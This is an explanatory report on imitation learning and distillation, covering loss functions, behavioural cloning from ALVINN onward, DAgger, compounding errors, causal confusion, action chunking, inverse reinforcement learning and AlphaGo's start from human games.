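# How AI systems acquire behaviour and capabilities from human demonstrations and from earlier models

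## What it means for a machine to learn from another agent

An AI system learns from another agent when it acquires a behaviour from a source that already has it. The source may be a person, such as a driver, pilot or writer, or a program, and increasingly it is an earlier AI model. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes how researchers widened the definition of imitation learning from copying human behaviour in particular tasks to copying any proficient agent, "human or otherwise".

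Engineers have practical reasons to train a machine on another agent's behaviour. A good driver cannot write down everything that goes into driving well, but can easily drive while a computer records. A robot that learned by trial and error might injure people nearby, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to start from an expert's behaviour in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. If the source is a slow program, a trained copy may run much faster. It is less clear how much else the learner picks up along with the skill, and whether it matters if the source is a model with its own objectives.

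A machine that learns from another agent is in much the same situation as a new cook who learns by watching a chef. Most of the ideas below are easier to understand in the cook's case first.

### Models, weights and training

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a description of a situation and returns a probability for each action the system could take next. In a self-driving car, the situation might be a camera image and the actions steering angles. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is called a policy, whether the actions are steering angles or tokens.

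Training changes a model's weights. Engineers choose a loss, a single number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The training program moves every weight a little in that direction, then repeats this with another batch of examples, often a great many times. Training, rather than a person, set the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

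Examples in a prompt can also change a language model's output. In *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, Türkoğlu (2026) reports that GPT-3's accuracy on a trivia test rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt included worked examples. But the examples didn't change the weights, and their effect lasted only while they remained in the prompt. This section uses "learning" to mean a change in the weights, so it doesn't count this effect as learning.

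### Measuring the gap between learner and source

Suppose the chef has a pan of onions and can stir, add salt or turn down the heat. At this point in the recipe, the chef stirs 70% of the time, adds salt 20% and turns down the heat 10%. We call these probabilities P. The new cook's probabilities, Q, are 40%, 20% and 40%.

The usual loss for comparing them is cross-entropy. For each option, take the negative logarithm of the learner's probability. This is close to zero when the learner is almost certain to choose the option, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Then average over the options, weighting each by how often the source chooses it:

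H(P, Q) = −Σ P(a) ln Q(a)

A close relative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short), uses the same weighting but compares the two probabilities directly:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

| Option | Chef, P | Cook, Q | −ln Q | Part of the cross-entropy | Part of the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stir | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.641 | 0.392 |
| Add salt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.322 | 0.000 |
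| Turn down the heat | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.092 | −0.139 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 1.055 | 0.253 |

The two totals differ by the entropy of P, 0.802, which measures how unpredictable the chef is. Training the cook cannot change this entropy, so any change to the cook that lowers one total lowers the other by the same amount. A perfect copy of the chef would have a cross-entropy of 0.802 and a KL divergence of zero.

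A single training step can be calculated by hand. A model produces a raw score for each option, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is Q − P, which is −0.3 for stirring, 0 for salting and +0.3 for turning down the heat. Subtracting those slopes from the scores changes the cook's probabilities to about 52%, 19% and 29%, and the loss falls from 1.055 to 0.911. In a real model, the scores depend on weights shared across all situations, so a correction made while cooking onions may also change how the model cooks fish.

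KL divergence is not symmetric: swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.331 instead of 0.253. The difference can be much larger. If the cook only ever stirred, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, because the chef sometimes does things this cook never does, but KL(Q‖P) would be only 0.357, because the chef often does the one thing this cook does. Training a learner to minimise KL(P‖Q) therefore pushes it to do everything the source does, while minimising KL(Q‖P) mostly discourages it from doing things the source would not do.

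We usually don't know the chef's full probabilities, P. The record shows only that the chef stirred on Tuesday, and the loss for that record is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. But over ten records, with seven stirs, two saltings and one turn of the dial, the average loss is 1.055, the same as with the full probabilities. With enough records, single choices provide the same information as P.

The loss for a written answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a collection of prompts and answers, reducing this loss so that the given answers become more probable. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, writes the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of the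 recorded answers, which is the total loss with the sign reversed.

The existing model, or base model, already has most of the final model's capabilities. According to figures that Türkoğlu cites, supervised fine-tuning of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

### Examples and rewards

Reinforcement learning does without the example. The model makes its own attempts, a person or a program gives each attempt a number, the reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more probable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as the largest possible average reward over answers y that the model itself produces for prompts x:

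maximise E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from the model

For the cook, this is a kitchen with no chef in it, where the only information is whether the plates come back empty.

This can work very well. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards that checked only whether the final answer was right and in the required format. Türkoğlu reports that its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. (Its base model had already learned from a large amount of text, so the model did not start from nothing.)

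In reinforcement learning, a model has to try a good action before a reward can reinforce it. If the model gives the right action a probability of one in a thousand, it will need about a thousand attempts on average to find it, whereas one demonstration shows it immediately. But a reward can reinforce an action that no demonstrator ever took. Gammelli and colleagues therefore suggest that reinforcement learning may be the better choice where attempts are easy to make, for instance in a good simulator, and warn that imitation may disappoint where the expert is inconsistent or not very good.

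Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are mathematically closer than they look. Jiang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, show that supervised fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. The reward is zero unless the model produces the recorded answer exactly, in which case it is one divided by the probability the model gave that answer. Copying is therefore like being rewarded for matching the source, with larger rewards for less likely matches. Matching an answer with a probability of 0.4 would give a reward of 2.5, and matching one with a probability of 0.01 would give 100.

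A machine that learns from a reward can still be learning from another agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions become the reward. The people's preferences shape what the model learns to write, even though they never show it what to write.

### What a source can supply

The most familiar signal is a record of what an expert did in each situation. Learning to predict the expert's action from the situation is called behavioural cloning. Sometimes the record shows the situations but not the actions, as if a cook had to work out what a chef did from photographs of the pan taken a minute apart. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call learning from such records implicit imitation, and note that methods for it have become much more common in recent years.

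For a language model, written text is also a record of actions, in which each token is an action and the text before it is the situation. A page of a novel therefore contains a few hundred demonstrations of how to continue a text, even though its author was not trying to teach anyone.

A model can provide the full probabilities behind its choices, which a person cannot. A chef may be able to explain why the onions needed stirring, but can't give probabilities such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the possible next actions. A model computes these probabilities at every step, and anyone with access to them can train a student model on them directly, which is the original form of distillation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reserve "distillation" for training on full probabilities and use "imitation" for training on chosen actions, but people who work on language models commonly use "distillation" even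 when the student sees only the teacher's text. This report uses the broader definition.

In all of these cases the source acts and the learner copies. The source can also grade the learner's own attempts. Off-policy training uses situations the source produced, and on-policy training uses situations the learner produced. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two using chess. A beginner who watches a grandmaster sees excellent moves, but in positions a beginner will rarely reach. A beginner who plays their own games practises in the right positions, but gets only one result per game and can't tell from it which move decided the game.

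A student learns more from a grade when the grade is more detailed. A reward at the end of an attempt carries the same small amount of information however long the attempt was. For example, a student that gets a sum wrong does not find out whether it mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic slip. A teacher that grades every step can show the student where the mistake is, but this teacher must be available throughout training, whereas a demonstration only has to be recorded once.

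### Skill, manner and aim

Suppose that after a year the cook can make the chef's onion soup. The cook may have picked up several things from the chef. One is the skill, the ability to get the result even when the onions are wet or the stove runs hot. Another is the manner, the features of the chef's behaviour that do not affect the result, such as tapping the spoon twice on the rim of the pot. A third is the aim, the outcome that the chef's choices tend to bring about across different situations. A chef who cooks to please the guests and one who cooks to keep costs down could make identical soup on most evenings.

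The same division applies to language models. Solving an equation is a skill, and opening every answer with a compliment is part of a model's manner. Its aim is whatever its answers tend to bring about over many conversations, which might be a better-informed user or one who keeps coming back. A student model can pick up one of these without the others. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy.

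Psychologists draw similar distinctions when they study children and animals. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) reviews terminology in which imitation means reproducing the demonstrated action faithfully, while emulation means copying the end result or the intention without copying the means. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* describes experiments, beginning with three- and four-year-olds and a transparent puzzle box, in which children copied steps that plainly did nothing to get the reward out. Adults also copy such steps, but chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip them and go straight for the reward.

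A novice often cannot tell which steps matter, so the children may be less foolish than they look. Letting a roast stand for twenty minutes looks like idleness to someone who does not know what it does to the meat. Gammelli and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty in robotics, since a demonstration contains much that is irrelevant to the task and has no labels marking those parts.

Aims are even harder to infer from behaviour. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had 14-month-old infants watch an adult lean forward and switch on a light-box with the forehead. Almost 70% of them later did the same from memory, while infants who had not seen it did not. The infants may have just copied the movement, or they may have assumed that the adult had some reason for not using a hand. A later study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, again found imitation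 from memory but no evidence that the infants were reasoning about why.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish machine learning methods that model why an expert acts as it does from the more common ones that model only how it acts. But a loss such as cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities the learner gives to actions in the recorded situations. Suppose a chef uses butter every night for a year in which it is both the cheapest and the tastiest fat in the kitchen. From the records, one cook learns to use butter, another to use whatever is cheapest, and a third to use whatever tastes best. All three use butter equally often in the recorded situations, so they have the same loss. They would behave differently if the price of butter doubled, but that never happens in the records.

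## Copying human actions step by step: behavioural cloning since 1988

Behavioural cloning means learning to predict a demonstrator's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it back at least to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. A well-known early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built to steer a van.

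### ALVINN

The first version of ALVINN learned from 1,200 artificial road images rather than from a human driver. Pomerleau used artificial images because it would have been difficult to photograph enough real roads in enough different conditions, as he explained in his 1988 paper, *ALVINN*. For each image, the correct answer was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead.

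The network had 1,217 inputs: a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, an 8-by-32 grid of laser range finder readings, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 outputs, 45 of them for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. That makes about 36,600 weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. After half an hour of training, the network could drive the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. A hand-written program at the same university had driven the path twice as fast, but its programmers had needed many months to reach a similar standard.

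Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a person's driving. The person drove at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while a computer trained the network to predict their steering from the camera image alone. The network had about 4,950 weights. After training, it could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had never encountered.

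Recordings of a good driver who keeps to the middle of the road don't show how to get back there from the edge. The network will need to do this as soon as its own steering is slightly off. Pomerleau anticipated this problem in 1988, when he was still only planning to train on a human driver.

He used a program to create the missing views. For every camera image, it produced 14 more by shifting the picture sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off course. It also adjusted the person's steering direction to bring the van back. The network learned to drive from about 50 camera images, or 750 examples counting the shifted copies. For the roughly 700 shifted copies, the correct steering direction came partly from geometry, because the person had never been in those positions.

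Many similar images from long straight roads would also make the network lose its ability to take curves and learn to steer straight ahead. The program therefore kept a pool of 200 examples and replaced 15 of them whenever a new camera image arrived. It replaced ten that the network already predicted well. It picked the other five at random, so that moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way would not pile up in the pool.

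Shifting the picture works for driving because the right steering correction is easy to calculate. Many other mistakes, such as half-burning a pan of onions, have no such formula for correcting them, so the recorded demonstrations still lack examples of how to recover.

### How errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in one out of a thousand situations taken from the expert's own runs, an error rate ε of 0.001. If a mistake had no effect on what came next, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average in a task of T steps, or 0.1 in a task of 100 steps.

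But a driver who steers the wrong way sees a different road a moment later. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the standard theory of prediction does not cover this situation. The theory assumes that a model is used on the same kinds of examples it was trained on, whereas a cloned policy's own actions determine which examples come next.

In the worst case, the policy never finds its way back after its first mistake, and every later action is wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is the chance of t − 1 right actions followed by a wrong one. From then on, T − t + 1 steps are wrong, including the first. The average number of wrong steps is therefore:

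Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), summed over t from 1 to T

For an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, this comes to 4.9, about 49 times as many as for a policy that recovers at once. Only about 9.5% of runs contain a mistake, but in those runs about half the steps are wrong on average.

A simpler formula gives an upper limit. The chance of a mistake by step t is at most tε, so the average number of wrong steps is at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T), which is never more than T²ε. Ross and Bagnell's result has the same form. If J is the average total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, then for an expert π* and a clone π:

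J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the policy recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the length of a task from 100 to 200 steps makes the damage almost four times as large, because the policy has more chances to make its first mistake and more time afterwards for that mistake to do harm.

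### DAgger

One way to fix this is to collect the expert's actions in the situations that the clone actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, made this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task. Record the situations and the expert's actions, and train a first policy on them.
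2. Let the policy perform the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the record, and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

In the kitchen, the chef would stand next to the cook and say what to do with the pan as it is now, however it got that way. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, since a bad first policy may reach situations that later policies never will. But Ross and colleagues note that letting the learned policy take all the actions after the first round often works best.

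The guarantee depends on a number u, the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from comparing a series of runs. The expert takes every action in the first run, the learner takes the first action in the second run, the first two in the third, and so on. Each new run adds one action by the learner, which is wrong with probability ε and then adds at most u to the cost. After T such changes, the learner performs the whole task, and the extra cost is at most uTε. DAgger has to train on the situations that the learner itself reaches because ε is the error rate in those situations.

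The full result allows for the several rounds of training. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations from all N rounds, and O(1) is an amount that does not grow with the length of the task. If the network cannot represent a policy that imitates the expert well in all those situations, ε_N is large and the guarantee is weak.

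With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the main term is 0.1 when u is 1, and 0.5 when u is 5. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is about 100 and the term is 10, the same as the limit for plain cloning. DAgger therefore helps most where the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, as a chef can by turning down the heat under a pan before the onions burn.

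Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, and it did better than earlier methods on both. The expert was a person in the racing game Super Tux Kart and a planning program that played almost perfectly in Super Mario Bros. A program is a convenient expert for DAgger because it can supply an action for any situation for as long as the computer is running. A language model that grades another model's attempts plays a similar role. Using a person is harder, and de Haan and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained car might get into. Most imitation learning still relies on demonstrations that people recorded in advance.

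### Whether longer tasks need more demonstrations

Ross and Bagnell's limit takes the policy's error rate as given, but an engineer usually wants to know how good a policy a set of recorded demonstrations can produce. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that these two approaches can give very different results. On a task that Ross and Bagnell constructed, a policy with error rate ε does about as badly as their limit allows, but cloning a single demonstration produces a policy as good as the expert.

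Rajaraman and colleagues then studied how closely imitation can match an expert. Suppose there are N demonstrations of H steps each, S possible situations, and up to one point to earn at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, cloning loses at most about SH²/N points compared with the expert. They also proved that for some tasks no method can do better, not even one like DAgger that can ask the expert what to do throughout N practice runs. In the worst case, a task twice as long therefore needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the loss the same.

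The difficulty arises when the learner reaches a situation that never came up in training. It has no information about what the expert would do there or what its own actions would lead to, so its action is a guess, and in the worst-case tasks a wrong guess causes a large loss. This is compatible with DAgger's guarantee, which is useful only when the learner can recover from mistakes with little loss. If the learner starts with full information about how the world responds to each action, its loss can grow with H^1.5 instead of H².

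In this analysis, a learner that sees what the expert does in one situation can infer nothing about any other. Neural networks do generalise between situations; ALVINN, for example, could drive on roads it had never seen. A 2024 analysis by Foster and colleagues was more favourable to cloning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes it as showing that a learner trained with log loss (the cross-entropy loss for recorded actions) may incur no penalty for a longer task.

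A simplified case shows how that can happen. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Call a candidate bad if it would depart from the expert in more than 2% of runs. A bad candidate has less than a 98% chance of matching a given demonstration from start to finish, so its chance of matching 1,000 of them is less than 0.98^1000, or about 1.7 in a billion. With a million candidates, the chance that any bad one matches every demonstration is below 0.2%. The learner can therefore pick any candidate that matches them all, and however many steps a run has, that candidate will almost certainly follow the expert to the end in at least 98% of runs.

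Log loss suits this argument because it adds up over the steps of a run, just as it does over the tokens of a written answer. A total loss of 0.02 means a 98% chance of following the expert for the whole run, regardless of its length.

This assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert, and that the number of candidates does not grow much with the length of the task, as it would if the learner needed a separate policy for every step. It also assumes that the total number of points available is fixed, for example one point for arriving. If every step is worth a point, a run that goes wrong at the start loses 1,000 points in a 1,000-step task but only ten in a ten-step task, so length matters again.

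### Causal confusion

A policy can also have a low error rate per step and still fail every time it matters. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Someone who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts the driver's braking very well.

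Suppose a one-minute recording of driving has ten images per second, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because of a pedestrian. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first image of the braking, when the light is still off, and in the first image after it, when the light is still on. It is right in the other 598 images, an accuracy of 99.7%. But a car that follows this rule will never start to brake, because its light comes on only after it brakes.

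Braking turns on the light, but the network has treated the light as the cause of braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* calls this causal misidentification. The hazard on the road is, in the terms of *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light. The light and the braking go together whenever the expert drives, so testing the network on more of the expert's driving will not reveal the problem. If the dashboard were covered, the same network would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

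De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one of them an extra input, the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this was a small symbol in the picture. Despite having more information, the networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to play equally well or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately than the other network but played worse.

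A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, had a similar result in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of the two networks was given its car's recent positions.

| | With the car's history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
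| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary so much that the difference between them is uncertain, but the network with the better predictions drove worse on all three measures. The history contains useful information as well as a record of past actions, so this experiment can't show which of the two caused the worse driving. The Atari tests are more convincing because they added only the previous action.

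Pomerleau faced a similar problem in 1988. One of ALVINN's outputs indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and one of its inputs was the same information for the previous image. The two were almost always identical, so the network could have learned to copy the input to the output without using the current image. To prevent this, he set that input to random values early in training.

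That solution requires knowing which input is the problem, and de Haan and colleagues assume that nobody knows. With ten inputs, the expert might have been using any of 1,024 combinations. They train one network to work with any combination by hiding a random selection of the inputs in each training example and marking which ones are hidden. Then they look for the right combination, either by asking the expert about the situations where the network's actions differ most between combinations, or by letting the network perform the task with different combinations and comparing the rewards.

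DAgger can also teach the clone that braking doesn't depend on the light. When the clone fails to brake for a pedestrian, the expert says to brake even though the light is off. But de Haan and colleagues report that asking the expert only about the disagreements solves the problem with orders of magnitude fewer questions.

### Continuous actions and robots

The theory so far is based on counting mistakes, which makes sense when the actions are separate options, such as tokens or the buttons on a game controller. But a steering angle or the position of a robot's hand is a continuous quantity, and a learner will almost never match the demonstrator's value exactly. It makes a small error at almost every step, and its performance depends on whether these errors shrink or grow over time.

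Suppose every action adds one millimetre to a robot's distance from its proper path. If each step also shrinks the existing distance by 10%, the robot will never be more than a centimetre off. If each step enlarges it by 10% instead, the robot will be 1.2 metres off after 50 steps and 138 metres off after 100.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that cloning can amplify errors even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away exponentially both when the system is left alone and when the expert is in control. They assumed that the expert is consistent and that its reactions don't change suddenly. In some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to the error on the demonstrations. This happens whichever algorithm produced the policy, and adding the same amount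 of random noise in every situation doesn't prevent it.

Their proof uses two possible worlds, and the demonstrations do not show the learner which one it is in. Each world has its own expert, whose reactions keep that world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate either expert poorly. Any policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilising the world it is in. Similarly, a driver who corrects too hard swings the car further to the other side with each correction. Demonstrations that stay close to the ideal path contain little information about how strongly to correct. ALVINN's shifted images supplied that information.

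In a simulation of one such system, ordinary cloning drifted further and further off course. Simchowitz and colleagues also tried random actions and no action at all. Both did worse at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy, because their errors did not accumulate.

Robot engineers were already using a method that can avoid this, called action chunking. The robot observes its situation once, predicts several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. The usual explanations for why observing less often can make a robot more accurate are that predicting in chunks encourages planning ahead or makes up for things the robot's sensors miss. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While the robot isn't observing, it can't overreact to its own errors,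 and if the system is stable, those errors shrink by themselves.

As a simplified case, suppose errors shrink by 10% per step when the policy does not react to them, and each reaction can triple them at worst. If the policy reacts at every step, an error can grow 2.7-fold each time. If it reacts only every 11 steps, the error first shrinks to 31%, and tripling that gives 94%, so the error can no longer grow. Zhang and colleagues proved that for stable systems, chunks of fairly modest length keep the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. This guarantee requires the robot to carry out the whole chunk, so it does not hold if the robot predicts eight actions but looks again after the first.

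They also tested chunking on a simulated task called "tool hang", with policies trained on 100 demonstrations. Carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. The policies had complete information about the state of the robot and the objects, so chunking can't have helped by making up for poor sensors.

Chunking depends on the system being stable. A robot arm often is, because the policy only chooses a position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there and damps small disturbances. A robot that has to balance may fall over if it acts without new observations. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in the worst case, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can avoid errors that grow exponentially.

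Many robots also use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into an action. Engineers usually choose them because experts do not all do the same thing. If half the drivers in a record pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average will hit the tree. ALVINN had similar trouble at forks in the road, where its output could switch back and forth between the two directions. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning even though the expert had only one way of doing the task. Chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further.

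The remaining option is to change the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that plain cloning works well if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible situations. Zhang and colleagues get some of this variety by adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The expert has to keep correcting for the disturbances, so the demonstrations include those corrections. If a person is operating the robot remotely (teleoperation), software could add the disturbance between the person's command and the robot's movement.

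Some of the demonstrations should stay undisturbed, because disturbances push the robot away from the expert's usual path. Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy trained only on disturbed runs can keep some error no matter how many demonstrations it gets. They also proved that training on both disturbed and undisturbed runs guarantees good imitation, even for some unstable systems, as long as the system responds smoothly and the expert can recover from small pushes.

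Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection, and the expert never has to comment on the learner's attempts. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it did about as well as more complicated methods that collect data in several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies sometimes performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use for training.

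## Inferring the demonstrator's aims and surpassing the demonstrator

A cloned policy copies what the expert did but not why, so it has no basis for adapting if the price of butter doubles. One alternative is to infer which reward would make the expert's behaviour sensible, then train the learner to maximise it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) addresses the first step. This step is the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and learns behaviour from it.

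A learner with the right reward could handle situations the expert never faced. It could also do better than an expert who has the right aim but makes mistakes.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In a simple example, a kitchen floor has nine tiles, three by three, with the stove on the top right tile. A chef enters at the bottom left, walks right to the wall, then up to the stove, and stays there. From any other tile, the chef also goes right first and then up.

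To test whether a reward fits this behaviour, we calculate the value V of each tile, which is the total reward the chef collects from there onwards. Each step counts 10% less than the one before, a common convention. The reward fits if the chef could never have moved to a tile with a higher value than the one actually chosen. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on Ng and Russell's work, derives the general condition, which has to hold for every tile s and every possible action a:

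Σ P(s′ | s, chef's action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability of ending up on tile s′, which matters if the floor is slippery. On a dry floor each move has only one outcome, so we can compare the values directly.

| Reward for each step | Value 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 tiles from the stove | If there is an exit at the start | If a wall blocks the stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the stove, 0 elsewhere | 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9, 10 | Walks to the stove | Any tile is as good as another |
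| 0 at the stove, −1 elsewhere | −3.4, −2.7, −1.9, −1, 0 | Leaves at once | Any tile is as good as another |
| 4 at the stove, 1 less per tile away | 31.0, 34.4, 37.1, 39, 40 | Walks to the stove | Stands next to the stove |
| 0 everywhere | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Either | Any tile is as good as another |

All four rewards fit, because the value never falls as the chef gets closer to the stove. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. The other three look like reasonable guesses, but a learner trained on them would behave differently if the kitchen changed. The second reward subtracts a point for every step spent away from the stove, so a learner that could end the run by leaving would do so immediately.

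Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. The IISc lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists Ng and Russell's work under maximum margin methods, which prefer rewards that make the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would give a margin of zero. These methods also need a limit on the size of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the margin by ten.

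In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed how a learner can do as well as an expert without anyone knowing what the expert wanted. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might be collisions, minutes in the right-hand lane and hard braking. Suppose an expert averages no collisions, eight minutes in the right-hand lane and two hard stops per trip. A learner with the same averages earns the same total reward whatever the weights are. But this fails if the expert also cared about something that isn't on the list, such as a passenger's comfort.

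Real experts are also inconsistent, and a strict test of optimality may then leave only useless rewards such as zero everywhere. Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this in 2008 using the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. When actions have certain outcomes, it gives each complete run a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward R:

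P(run) = exp(R(run)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible runs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A run that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

The kitchen allows 256 possible sequences of four moves, counting a step into the wall as standing still, and six of them end at the stove. If the reward is zero everywhere, all 256 are equally probable, so the chef should reach the stove in 2.3% of runs. The reward for reaching the stove has to be about 5.9 points to match a chef who gets there in 90% of runs. This method therefore rules out the zero reward while allowing for occasional wrong turns. It still can't distinguish the first two rewards in the table, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change the probability of any run when all runs have the same length.

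In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon trained a learner to imitate an expert without settling on a reward function. One network learns to distinguish the learner's situations and actions from the expert's, while the learner trains by reinforcement learning to make the two indistinguishable. The learner practises in situations it reaches itself, which limits compounding errors. However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the method produces a policy, not a reward function.

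### Go with and without human games

A learner that matches the expert's behaviour perfectly is exactly as good as the expert. The most direct way to surpass the expert is to train on a known reward, such as winning a game, as Google DeepMind did with the board game Go.

The Go program AlphaGo began by imitating human players. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a 13-layer network that learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger.

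DeepMind then trained a copy of the network with reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from games it won more probable. It beat the original imitator in more than 80% of games. DeepMind also trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. This network memorised the outcomes of human games when it trained on complete ones, so DeepMind instead used 30 million positions, each from a separate self-played game.

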